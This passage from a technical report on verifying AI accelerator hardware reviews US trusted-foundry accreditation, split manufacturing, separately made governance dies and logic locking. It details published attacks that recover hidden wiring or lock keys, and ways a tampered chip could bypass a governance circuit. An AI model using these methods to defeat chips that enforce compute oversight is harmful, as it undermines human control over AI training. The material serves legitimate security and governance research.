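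The Pentagon kept GlobalFoundries as its main trusted foundry despite the foreign ownership. In 2023 DMEA gave the company's plant in Malta, New York, Category 1A accreditation for processes including 12 nm, its most advanced. DMEA's director, Nicholas Martin, said this would give the Pentagon the most advanced node available from any accredited supplier for custom chips, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*. That September the Pentagon also signed a new ten-year contract with the company. It is worth up to $3.1 billion, with $17.3 million awarded at the start (GlobalFoundries, 2023).

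Plants have continued to change hands. IBM's former factory in East Fishkill, New York, went to GlobalFoundries and then to the chipmaker onsemi, and onsemi (2024) announced that DMEA had accredited the plant again in October of that year. A factory in Minnesota first gained Category 1A status in 2010 and had to be accredited again in 2017, when SkyWater was founded to run it, according to Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology*. Anyone who relies on an accreditation therefore has to check who owned the plant when it made the chips.

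The most recent public count, in Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*, is 83 companies on a list from September 2024, 19 more than in 2014. The total is a poor guide to access to advanced chips because many of the companies only design, package or test chips.

### Measured assurance and commercial factories

The Pentagon has been trying for some years to rely less on trusted foundries. Under an approach it calls Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, it would buy from ordinary commercial plants and judge the chips by evidence of their integrity, regardless of the plant's security clearances. In the defence act for 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to set standards for trusted supply chains. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that this work was three years late. It attributes the delay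 partly to the pandemic and partly to the difficulty of designing and staffing new procedures.

The study describes the accredited plants as "far behind the leading edge" and argues that the programme has cut the Pentagon off from modern design work as well as modern factories. It gives the hypothetical example of the Pentagon deciding in about 2018 to build its own AI supercomputer. Under its own security rules, the department would have had to make the chips at 90 nm, while commercial companies were spending billions on far better ones. The 90 nm figure is doubtful, because accredited suppliers were already offering 45 and 32 nm processes in 2016. But a 32 nm accelerator would not have been competitive in 2018 either.

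Cost is a further obstacle, largely unrelated to accreditation. Developing one advanced consumer chip can cost up to a billion dollars, which a company recovers by selling millions of units. The military buys so few chips that even raising an order from 10,000 to 100,000 would not make development worthwhile. The National Academies doubt that the Pentagon could design a competitive chip at the newest nodes even if manufacturing were free. They recommend that it use commercial plants and design kits wherever possible, and that it rewrite Instruction 5200.44 to allow this. The February 2024 version still makes accreditation the default for custom chips.

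The main trial of the new approach was Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial, or RAMP-C. It was meant to show that the military could safely use the most advanced manufacturing without a closed, secure factory (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). The Pentagon chose Intel, whose newest process at the time was 18A. According to Intel's announcements, the programme launched in September or October 2021.

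RAMP-C had three phases. Intel first developed the technology and the design tools, and then brought in early customers. In the third phase, which Intel (2024) announced in April of that year, customers sent finished designs to the factory and tested the prototypes. Two defence suppliers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, joined in January 2025, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips*. Commercial companies took part too. James (2026), in *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*, reports that the programme paid Nvidia to run test chips on 18A. (This process also puts the power wiring on the back of the chip, which matters for infrared inspection.)

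Intel (2026) declared the programme complete on 28 July. Its successor for volume production is Secure Enclave, a $3 billion effort that the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced in September 2024. The first order went to Intel. Secure Enclave will also draw on SHIP, an older Pentagon programme for advanced packaging that Intel joined in 2020.

RAMP-C produced prototypes and design tools, but it does not settle whether measured assurance works. That would take a published standard for the evidence and an independent test of whether that evidence can be used to detect altered chips, and the public accounts of RAMP-C describe neither. The Pentagon also still depends on a single American company. In its account of the programme, Intel describes itself as the only American company that develops and manufactures leading-edge chips, much as Mak described IBM's position in 2004.

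Measured assurance could in principle be more useful to an outsider than accreditation. A foreign state can't repeat a US background check, but it could study test results or images of a chip if someone shared them. The plans don't provide for such sharing. The National Academies expect Defense Department laboratories to do the supporting work and the NSA, or another part of the Pentagon, to analyse the threats.

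### Plants that make AI accelerators

As far as public announcements show, DMEA has not accredited any plant that makes leading AI accelerators. TSMC makes Nvidia's on its 5 nm and 3 nm generations, which are several generations newer than Malta's 12 nm process. A chart in the NDIA slides classes nodes from 3 micrometres down to 12 nm as mature or in current use, and 10, 7 and 5 nm as the state of the art. GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* (2026) still lists only Malta and the older plant in Burlington, Vermont, as the company's accredited facilities.

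The supplier count is two years old, and DMEA may have accredited more plants since. IBM reports an accreditation for security services at what it calls a US-based advanced microelectronics manufacturer. Accredited contractors may therefore already guard production inside a commercial factory that has no accreditation of its own, which would make the distinction between accredited and unaccredited plants less clear.

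Intel is the most likely route for an advanced accelerator to enter the scheme. Its 18A process is in the right generation, Nvidia has tried it, and Secure Enclave is supposed to offer trusted production in volume. But test chips are only an early step towards a product, and no public announcement suggests that Nvidia plans to move its main accelerators to Intel. Even if it did, those chips would presumably go through Intel's ordinary production unless a customer asked and paid for something stricter.

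GlobalFoundries could still make a smaller part, such as the separate guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose. That chip would do far less arithmetic than the accelerator, so a 12 nm process might be good enough. If so, an accredited plant could make the guarantee processor while TSMC made the rest. But the accreditation would not cover the circuits inside the accelerator that the guarantee processor relies on.

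### What a certificate tells an outsider

Suppose DMEA did accredit a factory that makes AI accelerators, and a foreign state received chips from its trusted line. The accreditation would give the state some reason to think that two of the five claims it needs to check are true: that the silicon follows the layout the foundry received, and that every unit from that line is the same. It would cover the line's whole output without destroying any chips, unlike the most thorough physical inspections.

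Nobody outside the scheme can work out how strong that reason is. The Pentagon publishes no estimate of how often an altered chip might get through an accredited line, and one would be hard to make. There are no confirmed cases of foundry tampering to count, so nobody can measure whether accredited plants are safer than ordinary ones. They may be much safer, and the reasoning behind vetting and custody records is sensible enough.

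The certificate does little to support the other three claims. DMEA accredits design companies, but it examines their staff and procedures. It doesn't check the published source code, compare that code with the layout, or search the rest of the chip for bypasses. A trusted foundry is supposed to build exactly what its customer ordered, so if the customer ordered a hidden shut-off, the foundry would build it and not disclose it.

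DMEA also requires trusted sources to protect chips from unauthorised reverse engineering and from "evaluation of their possible vulnerabilities", so an accredited foundry would have to keep outsiders from finding anything hidden in its chips. This makes sense for a missile, because an enemy who understood the chip could exploit it. But a verifier wants to do this kind of evaluation, and would need the Pentagon's permission.

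Even Americans have trouble seeing the findings behind an accreditation. The Government Accountability Office issued its full 2015 report on the programme for official use only, because the Pentagon considered parts of it sensitive. Mak had to leave details out of her public testimony, including some about the alternatives to IBM's factories. A Chinese regulator is therefore unlikely to be allowed to read the audit of a particular plant.

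The Pentagon and the NSA, which promoted the Clipper chip, jointly created the Trusted Foundry programme, and its staff hold US government clearances. China would therefore be more suspicious of an H20 from an accredited plant than of one from TSMC. The programme was never meant to reassure such a buyer, but its certificate is therefore useless, or worse, in the case where a verifier has most reason to want one.

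A private buyer in the United States that trusts its own government is in a better position, because it might reasonably treat accreditation as evidence that a foreign power has not tampered with its chips. Accreditation would still give the buyer no information about what the chip's designer put in.

### Whether allies could accept it

Governments other than China's might still accept the accreditation. Many allies already rely on American judgements about chips when they buy American weapons. Countries that fly the F-35 fighter, for example, do not take its electronics apart to check every circuit. These allies might also accept the Pentagon's assurances about an accelerator, particularly if their main worry is tampering by China.

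In 2017 the accredited suppliers included an IBM packaging plant in Bromont, Quebec, and a foundry in Sydney, Australia. The criteria can therefore work in another country if its government cooperates. The United States examined plants in Canada and Australia, but this gave neither country a right to examine American ones.

The comparison with weapons is also imperfect. When allies buy an American weapon, US forces usually rely on the same chips, so a hidden flaw would endanger Americans too, and the United States has a strong motive to keep such flaws out. Exported accelerators can differ from domestic ones, as the H20 did, and the United States could add a governance circuit only to exports. The certificate can therefore reassure an ally worried about China more than one worried about being cut off by Washington.

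### Requirements for a multinational version

A version that several states could trust would have to reverse some of the scheme's basic choices. Each state would need its own inspectors, or inspectors it had agreed to, in the places where someone could change the design: the office that prepares the layout file, the mask shop and the store where the masks are kept. The inspectors, or their tamper-evident seals and cameras, would have to stay in place for the whole production run. An annual review is too infrequent if the states suspect each other of wanting to swap a mask between reviews.

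The paperwork would have to cover the chips themselves, with at least a record for each batch that links the serial numbers to one mask set, and the mask set to a hash of the layout file. A verifier could then examine the layout once and know which chips it applied to. This is technically easy, and a foundry probably keeps most of these records already. Getting the maker to let somebody read the layout is harder. The states could limit the reading to a few people in a closed room, or appoint a neutral body to do it.

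US clearances reassure the United States because its own agencies vet the staff. If rivals were involved, no single vetting process would satisfy everyone, so the parties should probably assume that any one person might be disloyal. They could require two people from different sides to be present whenever anyone opens a file or moves a mask. They would also distrust the computers that check the hashes.

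American law would hinder foreign inspection of a plant in the United States. The National Academies note that two sets of export rules restrict the technical information that companies may share with foreigners, including those who work in the country without permanent residence. They complain that these rules already keep skilled engineers out of Pentagon projects. A Chinese inspector in a leading American factory would need a much bigger exception, since the United States has spent years trying to keep this manufacturing knowledge from China. A plant in Taiwan or South Korea would face similar objections under different laws.

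The foundry would also have to agree. The Pentagon has struggled to get foundries to do so because, as Mak explained, its orders are too small to influence the commercial market. Governments that acted together on AI accelerators would have more influence, because these chips are now among the foundries' most important products and a foundry could not afford to lose the right to sell them. But even a willing foundry has to protect its process and the designs of its other customers, whose chips are made in the same building and often on the same machines. The inspectors would probably have to work on a separate line or behind partitions, and somebody would have to pay for the lost output.

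## Split manufacturing

Split manufacturing protects a design by limiting what the foundry can learn about it, whereas an accredited plant vets the people who handle it. An advanced foundry that the designer doesn't trust makes the transistors and the lowest wires, then ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted plant, which adds the upper wiring. The first foundry never receives the drawings of the upper layers, so it can't see many of the connections between gates. If it can't work out what a gate does, it will have trouble copying the chip or choosing where to put a Trojan.

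Split manufacturing is possible because only the transistors require the newest machines, while the upper wires are coarse enough for an older plant to make. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the proposal to a white paper that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford sent to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, in about 2006. IARPA, the equivalent agency for the US intelligence services, later led much of the research.

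### Where to make the cut

Engineers number the metal layers from the bottom up, starting with M1. Splitting the work at a lower layer withholds more connections from the first foundry but requires a more advanced second plant. In *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, a briefing to would-be contractors, Polla (2011) explained that the wires of the first metal layer are as closely spaced as the transistors. The spacing is about 1.5 times as wide in the middle layers, and ranges from twice as wide up to 2 micrometres in the top layers. A plant that took over right after M1 would therefore need machines about as good as the foundry's, and a customer with access to such a trusted plant would have little reason to split the work.

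A cut at a high metal layer makes the chip easier to finish but hides little of the design. In one large test circuit that Perez and Pagliarini discuss, a cut at M8 leaves only 1.2 per cent as many unconnected wire ends as a cut at M2. The M8 layer mostly distributes power, so its layout would be of little use to a thief or saboteur anyway.

Ready-made circuit blocks further limit where the designer can cut. Standard cells typically use two metal layers and memories four or five, so cutting below those layers means redesigning the blocks. Some suppliers give the designer only the outline of a block and leave the foundry to fill in the layout, so the designer can't split it. An AI accelerator has a lot of memory on its main die, so its designer would probably have to cut above M4 or redesign the memory.

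The two factories' rules also have to fit together. Advanced foundries form each via and the wire above it in a single step, so the cut must leave a metal layer on top. The second plant then has to land its vias on wires that another company made. Perez and Pagliarini give the basic condition:

wire width at the first foundry ≥ via width at the second + 2 × the second plant's safety margin

If the second plant's smallest via is 100 nm wide and needs a margin of 20 nm on each side, the wires below must be at least 140 nm wide. The finest wires in a 5 nm process are several times narrower. Modern processes also have many rules about the shapes of vias and wire ends, so meeting this width condition is not enough.

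### Alignment, yield and liability

NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), written by a working group of defence contractors, chip companies and officials, lists the practical obstacles to split manufacturing. The second foundry has to align its masks with patterns the first one printed, which generally requires the first to share details of its process. The new layers must also stick to the old ones and expand with them when heated.

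Engineers can overcome these problems on a small scale. Perez and Pagliarini cite three demonstrations with almost no faulty chips and a performance loss of about 5 per cent. But NDIA points out that every new pairing of plants is in effect a new manufacturing process, which someone has to develop and qualify. Customers also expect design tools and circuit blocks already proven on that process. NDIA cites an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing such blocks for TSMC alone.

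Split manufacturing also makes it hard to determine which company is responsible for a bad wafer. The first foundry can't fully test a circuit that has no upper wiring, so it may pass defective wafers to the second. If the finished chips fail, each company has reason to blame the other, so they would need a contract that divides the losses. They would also have to license some of their most sensitive process information to each other. NDIA concluded that split manufacturing would not be practical in the near future, though it acknowledged that this could change.

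### What IARPA's programme built

IARPA announced the Trusted Integrated Chips programme in 2011. Polla, who ran the office in charge, wanted to let US agencies use the best foreign foundries with "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuits. Under his plan, the foreign foundry would use 15 to 25 masks and a secure American plant would use one to eight more. The work would start at 130 nm and reach 22 nm in about four years.

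Polla also raised a more radical option, in which the foreign foundry makes only a uniform array of devices and the American plant wires them into a circuit. The foundry can't learn the chip's purpose from such an array, and an inspector can check a regular pattern more easily. He conceded that design quality would suffer significantly.

According to Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013), GlobalFoundries did the front-end work for the first chips and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, made the wiring. Six organisations designed circuits and added their own special layer on top:

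- Raytheon added an image sensor.
- Bell Labs added optical components.
- Northrop Grumman added high-frequency radio circuits.
- Stanford added an experimental type of memory.
- Carnegie Mellon added tiny mechanical devices.
- Cornell added ultrasonic communication to a reprogrammable chip.

By October 2013 the programme was moving to 65 nm, and it planned to reach 28 nm the following year.

The clearest published result comes from Carnegie Mellon. *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication* (Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues, 2014) measured 130 nm test chips split after M1 and reported negligible loss of speed or increase in area. This shows that the process works for small circuits on a node that was already old, but it is much weaker evidence that the process would work for a die of 80 billion transistors.

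Split manufacturing also relies on the two plants not sharing what they know. In this programme, both halves of the process ended up with the same owner when GlobalFoundries took over IBM's factories, including Burlington.

### Guessing the missing wires

Layout software places connected cells close together, because short wires save space, power and time. This makes many of the connections that the designer wants to hide easier to guess. The foundry knows the cell library, so it can easily recognise the gates in the partial layout. It then has to match up the loose wire ends, and the nearest candidate is often the right one.

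Rajendran and colleagues published the first such "proximity attack" in 2013. Their program picks an unconnected input and lists the unconnected outputs in other blocks of the circuit. It discards any that would make a signal loop back on itself, joins the input to the nearest remaining output, and moves on to the next input. On a set of small test circuits from 1985, it got 96 per cent of the connections right on average.

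These circuits were easy to attack because the largest had only about 3,500 gates and the researchers had divided each design into blocks with few connections between them. Designers now often let the software place the whole circuit at once. When Wang and colleagues (2018) tried the original attack on circuits laid out this way, it recovered 42 per cent of the connections in the 3,500-gate circuit and less than 1 per cent in one with 94,000 gates.

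Wang and colleagues did better by solving for all the connections together. They treated each possible connection as a route with a penalty, and looked for the set of routes that joined everything up with the lowest total penalty. They based the penalties and limits on further clues in the layout: a gate can drive only so much load, a signal has to arrive within one clock cycle, and a loose wire usually points towards its destination.

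Perez and Pagliarini collected the results of these and other attacks:

| Attack | Gates in test circuit | Split layer | Connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pin (Rajendran and colleagues, 2013) | 6 | Not stated | 100% |
| Nearest pin (Rajendran and colleagues, 2013) | 3,513 | Not stated | 94% |
| Placement of cells (Magaña and colleagues, 2016) | 847,000 | M2 | 5.5% |
| Network flow (Wang and colleagues, 2018) | 3,513 | Not stated | 93% |
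| Network flow (Wang and colleagues, 2018) | 94,249 | Not stated | 17% |
| Machine learning (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) | 847,000 | M4 | 2.6% |
| Machine learning (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) | 847,000 | M6 | 2.1% |
| Logic solver with a working chip (Chen and colleagues, 2019) | 94,249 | Not stated | Whole circuit, or one that computes the same |

The low scores on the largest circuit are somewhat misleading. Zhang and colleagues' program rarely picked the right partner for a loose end, but at M6 the right partner was on its shortlist 83 per cent of the time. An attacker looking for one signal may not need the rest of the circuit. The program needed complete layouts to learn from. Perez and Pagliarini see this as a possible obstacle, but a large foundry has plenty of such layouts from its other customers.

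Chen and colleagues gave each loose end a switch that could connect it to any possible partner, regardless of distance, and used a logic solver to search for the switch settings that made the circuit behave like a real chip. This worked on every circuit they tried, the largest of which had about 190,000 gates. The attacker needs a working chip for comparison, which Perez and Pagliarini consider a severe limitation because military chips are not on open sale.

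AI accelerators are sold commercially, so the foundry that makes them could buy one and use what it learns to alter later batches. Judging by the circuit sizes tested, a whole accelerator is far too large for the solver. But the signature checker in one of Petrie's security blocks has only about 9,000 gates, which is well within the solver's range if the attacker can find the checker and test it separately.

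These figures stop in 2019 and are best treated as a minimum, because researchers have since applied newer kinds of machine learning to the problem. One such attack, UN-SPLIT, cited in *MaliGNNoma* (2024), uses a graph neural network to predict the missing connections.

### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence is to swap some of the pins so that the nearest one is wrong, but it doesn't work very well. When Rajendran and colleagues tried it on their 3,513-gate circuit, the share of correct guesses fell only from 94 to 91 per cent. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) reports an average of 87 per cent correct guesses against this defence.

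Moving the cells themselves helps more. Sengupta and colleagues (2017) sorted the gates into groups with no internal connections and placed each group together, so neighbouring gates were never connected to each other. With a cut at M1, this reduced the recovered share in the same circuit from 13 to 2 per cent, while power, delay and area each increased by less than 10 per cent.

Designers can also lift wires, which means routing them above the cut, where the first foundry won't see them. Lifting wires indiscriminately adds a lot of area and power, so *Concerted Wire Lifting* (2018) selects the ones that would mislead an attacker most, such as wires that feed many gates. On the 3,513-gate circuit, this reduced the recovered share from 98 per cent to zero, averaged over cuts at M3, M4 and M5. It increased area by 17 per cent and power by 9 per cent.

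*Raise Your Game* reaches the same score with a different method. The designer scrambles some of the connections before laying out the chip, so that the layout software optimises the wrong circuit, and then restores the right connections in the upper wiring. The total overhead was under 10 per cent.

The score of zero applies only to a proximity attack on a small circuit. A solver that compares the circuit with a working chip doesn't need distance clues, so scrambling them may not stop it. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* therefore hides a secret key in the upper wiring, which makes the method similar to logic locking.

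### k-security

Most of these defences are useless if the foundry gets hold of the netlist. Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, in *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (2013), proposed one that still works. They assume that the attacker has the whole netlist and only needs to match each gate on the silicon to a gate in the netlist. A layout is k-secure if the first foundry can't narrow any gate down to fewer than k gates in the netlist.

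Suppose the netlist contains four AND gates, A, B, C and D, and D's output signals that a licence is valid. The designer lifts every wire that touches them, so the foundry sees four identical gates in positions 1 to 4. If the designer assigned the positions at random, an attacker who alters the gate in position 3 has a 1 in 4 chance of hitting D. In general, with at least k indistinguishable gates, the chance is at most 1/k.

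Suppose the designer leaves one wire below the cut, running from position 3 to an inverter. If D is the only one of the four gates that feeds an inverter, the attacker knows that D is in position 3, and k falls to 1 for the whole chip, because a chip's k is the lowest k of any of its gates.

An attacker could also alter all four gates, which would be certain to hit D but would give an inspector more changes to find. *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (2019) estimates that this increases the risk of detection by up to k times. For the defense to work, the four gates also need to do different jobs. If A, B, C and D were the same gate in four copies of a security block, an attacker trying to disable every copy would want to change all four.

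This protection requires much more wiring. Perez and Pagliarini report that for one very small test circuit, Imeson and colleagues reached a k of 48 by lifting all the wires, which increased the total wire length by 477 per cent. An attacker would still have about a 2 per cent chance of guessing right. Imeson and colleagues also didn't test their layouts against a proximity attack. If D sits close to the gates it connects to, the four positions are not equally likely, and the attacker's chance of guessing right is higher than 1/k.

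### What publication undoes

Split manufacturing protects a designer by hiding design details from the foundry, but a verifier needs the maker to publish those details. Perez and Pagliarini argue that ordinary split manufacturing provides no security once the foundry has the netlist. Publishing only the source code would reveal a little less, but the foundry would still know what to look for.

With a k-secure layout, the maker could publish the source code and the netlist, but not the upper wiring, which shows exactly which gate is which. Yet a verifier needs the complete layout to compare it with the chip. In principle, the maker could publish the layout after the first foundry had delivered all its wafers, because the foundry could no longer use the information against those chips. The maker would then need a new arrangement of the gates and a new mask set for the next batch.

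An outsider also has to trust the finishing plant, which prints the connections that make the gates into a governance circuit and could leave one out or add another. The US government could use an accredited plant, but China would have no reason to trust one. China could offer to finish the wafers itself if it had a suitable plant and the maker gave it the upper layout. But if the chips were supposed to enforce limits on Chinese AI training, the United States would then have to trust the Chinese plant.

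Split manufacturing makes tampering at the first foundry harder, which gives the verifier some reason to think that the silicon follows the layout. But even a perfect split produces no evidence about any particular chip. *Efficient and secure split manufacturing via obfuscated built-in self-authentication* (2015) points out that split manufacturing also doesn't stop Trojans that need no particular target. If the designer has put in a backdoor, split manufacturing hides it from the foundry too.

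### A separately made governance die

Designers can also divide a product into complete chips and join them in the package. Garg and Rajendran (2017) treat this as a second form of split manufacturing, with different foundries making different parts of the circuit. *3D Integration* (2019) traces the version with stacked chips to a 2008 outline by Tezzaron Semiconductor. It notes that dividing a design among more chips gives designers more freedom to separate sensitive parts, but can make the layout more expensive.

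In the version useful for governance, a small die holding the governance circuit, such as Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor, sits beside the accelerator and is made in a different plant. *TetrisLock* (2025), a paper on quantum circuits, describes a similar arrangement for ordinary chips, with a trusted "control" layer made in an older process and an untrusted "computation" layer made in an advanced one.

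This avoids most of the manufacturing problems of a split wafer. Each foundry makes a whole chip by its own rules and can test it before delivery. Packagers already combine dies from different companies, as they do with the H100 and its memory. NDIA expected the approach to have merit for many military projects, but warned that development would cost more and that the new connections between the chips could reduce speed and security.

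More importantly for a verifier, the protection doesn't rely on secrecy, so the maker can publish the governance die's entire layout. The maker can also use an older process, which makes the die easier to inspect. The verifier still has to trust the die's foundry or inspect samples of the dies it makes.

The accelerator remains as hard to check as before. In slides from February 2017, NDIA (2017) warned that the untrusted chip in such a pair is still vulnerable to Trojans, and suggested the strategy "wrap & monitor". A governance die that controls all traffic between the accelerator and the outside world would do roughly that. The die could cut off the accelerator's data itself, whereas if it only sent a stop signal, the verifier would have to trust that the accelerator would stop.

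Counting computation is harder for a governance die than blocking data. The H100 exchanges terabytes of data a second with the memory in its own package, and a small die made in an older process would struggle to carry that traffic. If the die monitored only the package's external connections, it could miss a lot of computation on data already inside the package. Training a large model requires many accelerators to exchange results regularly, so the die would still detect traffic from a large run. It could only estimate the amount of computation behind that traffic, unless it relied on counters inside the accelerator, which a Trojan could falsify.

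A governance die could also check the accelerator's answers. *Inspiring trust in outsourced integrated circuit fabrication* (Garg, 2017) mentions "verifiable ASICs", which pair an outsourced chip with one from a trusted but less advanced foundry. The outsourced chip must supply a proof with each result, and the trusted chip checks the proof. This can catch wrong results, but it doesn't rule out that the accelerator did other work or leaked data.

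Someone also has to confirm that the package contains the right dies and no wiring that bypasses them. The packager could connect an extra wire to the accelerator's test port, or swap the governance die for an altered copy. A cryptographic key in the genuine die would help the verifier detect a swap, but not an extra wire. For that, the verifier would have to examine the package's wiring, and would still need the accelerator's layout to know whether an apparently harmless pin could carry data.

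## Logic locking

Instead of withholding the upper wiring from the foundry, as split manufacturing does, logic locking withholds a secret number called the key. The designer adds gates that take the key's bits as extra inputs. The foundry makes the whole chip, but the chip computes wrongly until someone the designer trusts loads the key. Many papers call the technique logic encryption, though most schemes don't encrypt anything.

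Roy, Koushanfar and Markov introduced the idea in *EPIC* (2008), short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits". A foundry that has the layout can copy the design, or make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the extras. Neither the copies nor the extra chips work without the key. Researchers later proposed locking as a defence against targeted Trojans too, for the same reason as split manufacturing.

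### A lock on a two-gate circuit

Suppose a governance circuit lets an accelerator run if it has a valid licence (a) and some usage allowance left (b), or if it is in a factory test mode (c). This takes one AND gate and one OR gate:

y = (a AND b) OR c

To lock the circuit, the designer puts an XOR gate after the AND gate and an XNOR gate on the wire from c, each with a key bit as its second input. The XOR gate passes its signal on unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the key bit is 1. The XNOR gate does the opposite. The locked circuit is:

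y = ((a AND b) XOR k₁) OR (c XNOR k₂)

The right key is k₁ = 0, k₂ = 1. If someone loads k₁ = 1, k₂ = 1 instead, the chip runs without a licence and stops when it has both a licence and an allowance. With any of the three wrong keys, the chip gives the wrong answer on at least half of the eight possible inputs.

After manufacture, the owner stores the key in on-chip memory that is meant to prevent others from reading it. The foundry has to test the chips for defects before the owner loads the key, because otherwise it would have working chips. Guin and Subramanyan (2019), in *Logic Locking*, therefore list testing without the key as a basic requirement for a lock.

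### The satisfiability attack

A 128-bit key has far too many values to try one by one. But the foundry has the locked netlist, and once the product is on sale it can also buy a working chip. It can't read the key out of the chip, but it can feed in any input and see the output. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) describes this attacker and credits two research groups with showing that this access is enough to find the key.

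*Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) describes an attack that uses a satisfiability solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. The attacker gives the solver two copies of the locked circuit with the same inputs but separate keys, and has it search for an input that makes the copies produce different outputs. The attacker then tries that input on a working chip and rules out every key that would give a different output from the chip's. These steps repeat until the solver can find no such input, at which point any remaining key makes the circuit work correctly.

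On the two-gate circuit, the solver might first pick a = 1, b = 1, c = 0:

| Key (k₁, k₂) | Output for a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | Output for a = 0, b = 0, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (right) | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The working chip outputs 1, which rules out the last key. The solver next finds that the three remaining keys do not all give the same output for a = 0, b = 0, c = 0. The chip outputs 0, which rules out two more and leaves only the correct key. If the solver had picked the second input first, one query would have been enough.

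Subramanyan and colleagues tried the attack on 441 circuits locked by six published schemes and recovered the key for 418, or 95 per cent. They report in their announcement, *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, that the attack often worked even when the lock increased chip area by 50 per cent. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, in *Security analysis of Anti-SAT*, put the time at a few hours at most. Satisfiability problems can be extremely hard in the worst case, but Guin and Subramanyan note that modern solvers regularly handle practical ones with millions of variables.

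The attack requires some access to the chip's internals. Real chips store values from one step to the next, so the attacker needs to use the scan chain. Zhou, Jiang and Kong point out in *CycSAT* that the usual version of the attack assumes the attacker can do this. An owner who disables the scan chain before selling the chip makes the attack harder, but also makes faults in the field harder to diagnose.

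### Resistance and wrong outputs

The attack is fast because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, a single query often rules out a large number of keys. A short calculation shows how this depends on the lock. Suppose every wrong key errs on at least a share e of all inputs. A randomly chosen query then rules out any given wrong key with a probability of at least e. If the key has k bits, the expected number of wrong keys left after q queries is at most:

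2ᵏ × (1 − e)^q

For small e, this falls below one after about 0.7 × k / e queries. For a 128-bit key, the numbers are:

| Share of inputs on which a wrong key errs | Random queries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 128 |
| 1 in 100 | 8,800 |
| 1 in a million | 89 million |
| 1 in 2⁶⁴ | 1.6 × 10²¹ |

At a billion queries a second, the queries in the third row take a tenth of a second and those in the last row take about 52,000 years. The designer can therefore force the attacker to make an impractical number of queries only by accepting wrong keys that hardly ever cause an error.

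SARLock, published in 2016, adds a circuit that compares the input with the loaded key and flips the output if they match, unless the key is the right one. Each wrong key then causes an error on only one input, so each query rules out only one key. With a 64-bit key, the attacker may need 1.8 × 10¹⁹ queries. But a pirate who loads any wrong key gets a chip that errs on only one input in 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the chip processes a billion random inputs a second, its customer will see an error about once every 585 years. Anti-SAT, published the same year, uses a different circuit but has the same weakness.

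Later schemes loosened the trade-off a little. Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL, 2017) builds in wrong outputs for inputs that differ from a secret pattern in a set number of bits, and adds a second circuit that corrects them if the key is right. With a 64-bit pattern and a difference of two bits, there are 2,016 such inputs, so a wrong key errs on at most 4,032. At a billion random inputs a second, that is only about one error every 53 days. The designer can increase the number of differing bits, but this also lets an attacker learn more from each query. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) credits Zhou with a general theory of this trade-off, based on learning theory.

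Another defense combined the two kinds of lock, one to produce obvious errors and one to make the solver take too long. In *Double DIP*, Shen and Zhou (2017) defeated combinations that included SARLock. Attacks of this type find a key that is almost right, so only rare errors remain. In *SAT-based Bit-flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions*, Shen, Rezaei and Zhou went further and separated the two groups of key bits so that they could attack each lock on its own.

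Besides increasing the number of queries, a designer can make each one harder for the solver to find. *Late Breaking Results* (2024) describes a second family of defences that do this by building look-up tables or blocks of reprogrammable logic into the circuit. A look-up table is a small memory that can imitate any gate, depending on its contents. The calculation above doesn't measure the security of such locks, because it includes only the number of queries and not the work of finding a key that fits the answers. Their security depends on how well solvers perform against them, which is hard to predict. For example, one group added feedback loops to its circuits and claimed that the attack could not handle them, but Zhou and colleagues found that the original attack still worked in some cases and that a modified version could handle the loops systematically.

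### Attacks without a working chip

The extra circuits are often easy to find in the netlist. A 64-bit comparison almost never succeeds, so its output is nearly always 0, which is unusual for a wire in an ordinary circuit. Guin and Subramanyan describe a 2016 attack that estimates how often each wire carries a 1, picks out the suspicious one and removes the block behind it. The attacker never learns the key but ends up with a circuit that doesn't need one. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (Saha, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) reports that FALL, a 2019 attack, finds similar traces in SFLL and often needs no working chip either.

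Simple locks leak even more information. In the two-gate circuit, the XOR gate goes with a key bit of 0 and the XNOR gate with a 1, so anyone who recognises the gates can work out the key. Designers try to prevent this by running the locked netlist through synthesis software, which merges and rearranges gates. But *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software makes predictable changes close to the key gate, and that machine-learning programs can be trained to recognise them. Another attack, SCOPE, sets a key bit to 0 and then to 1, and has design software simplify the circuit each time. A wrong value often makes part of the circuit redundant, so the two results differ in size.

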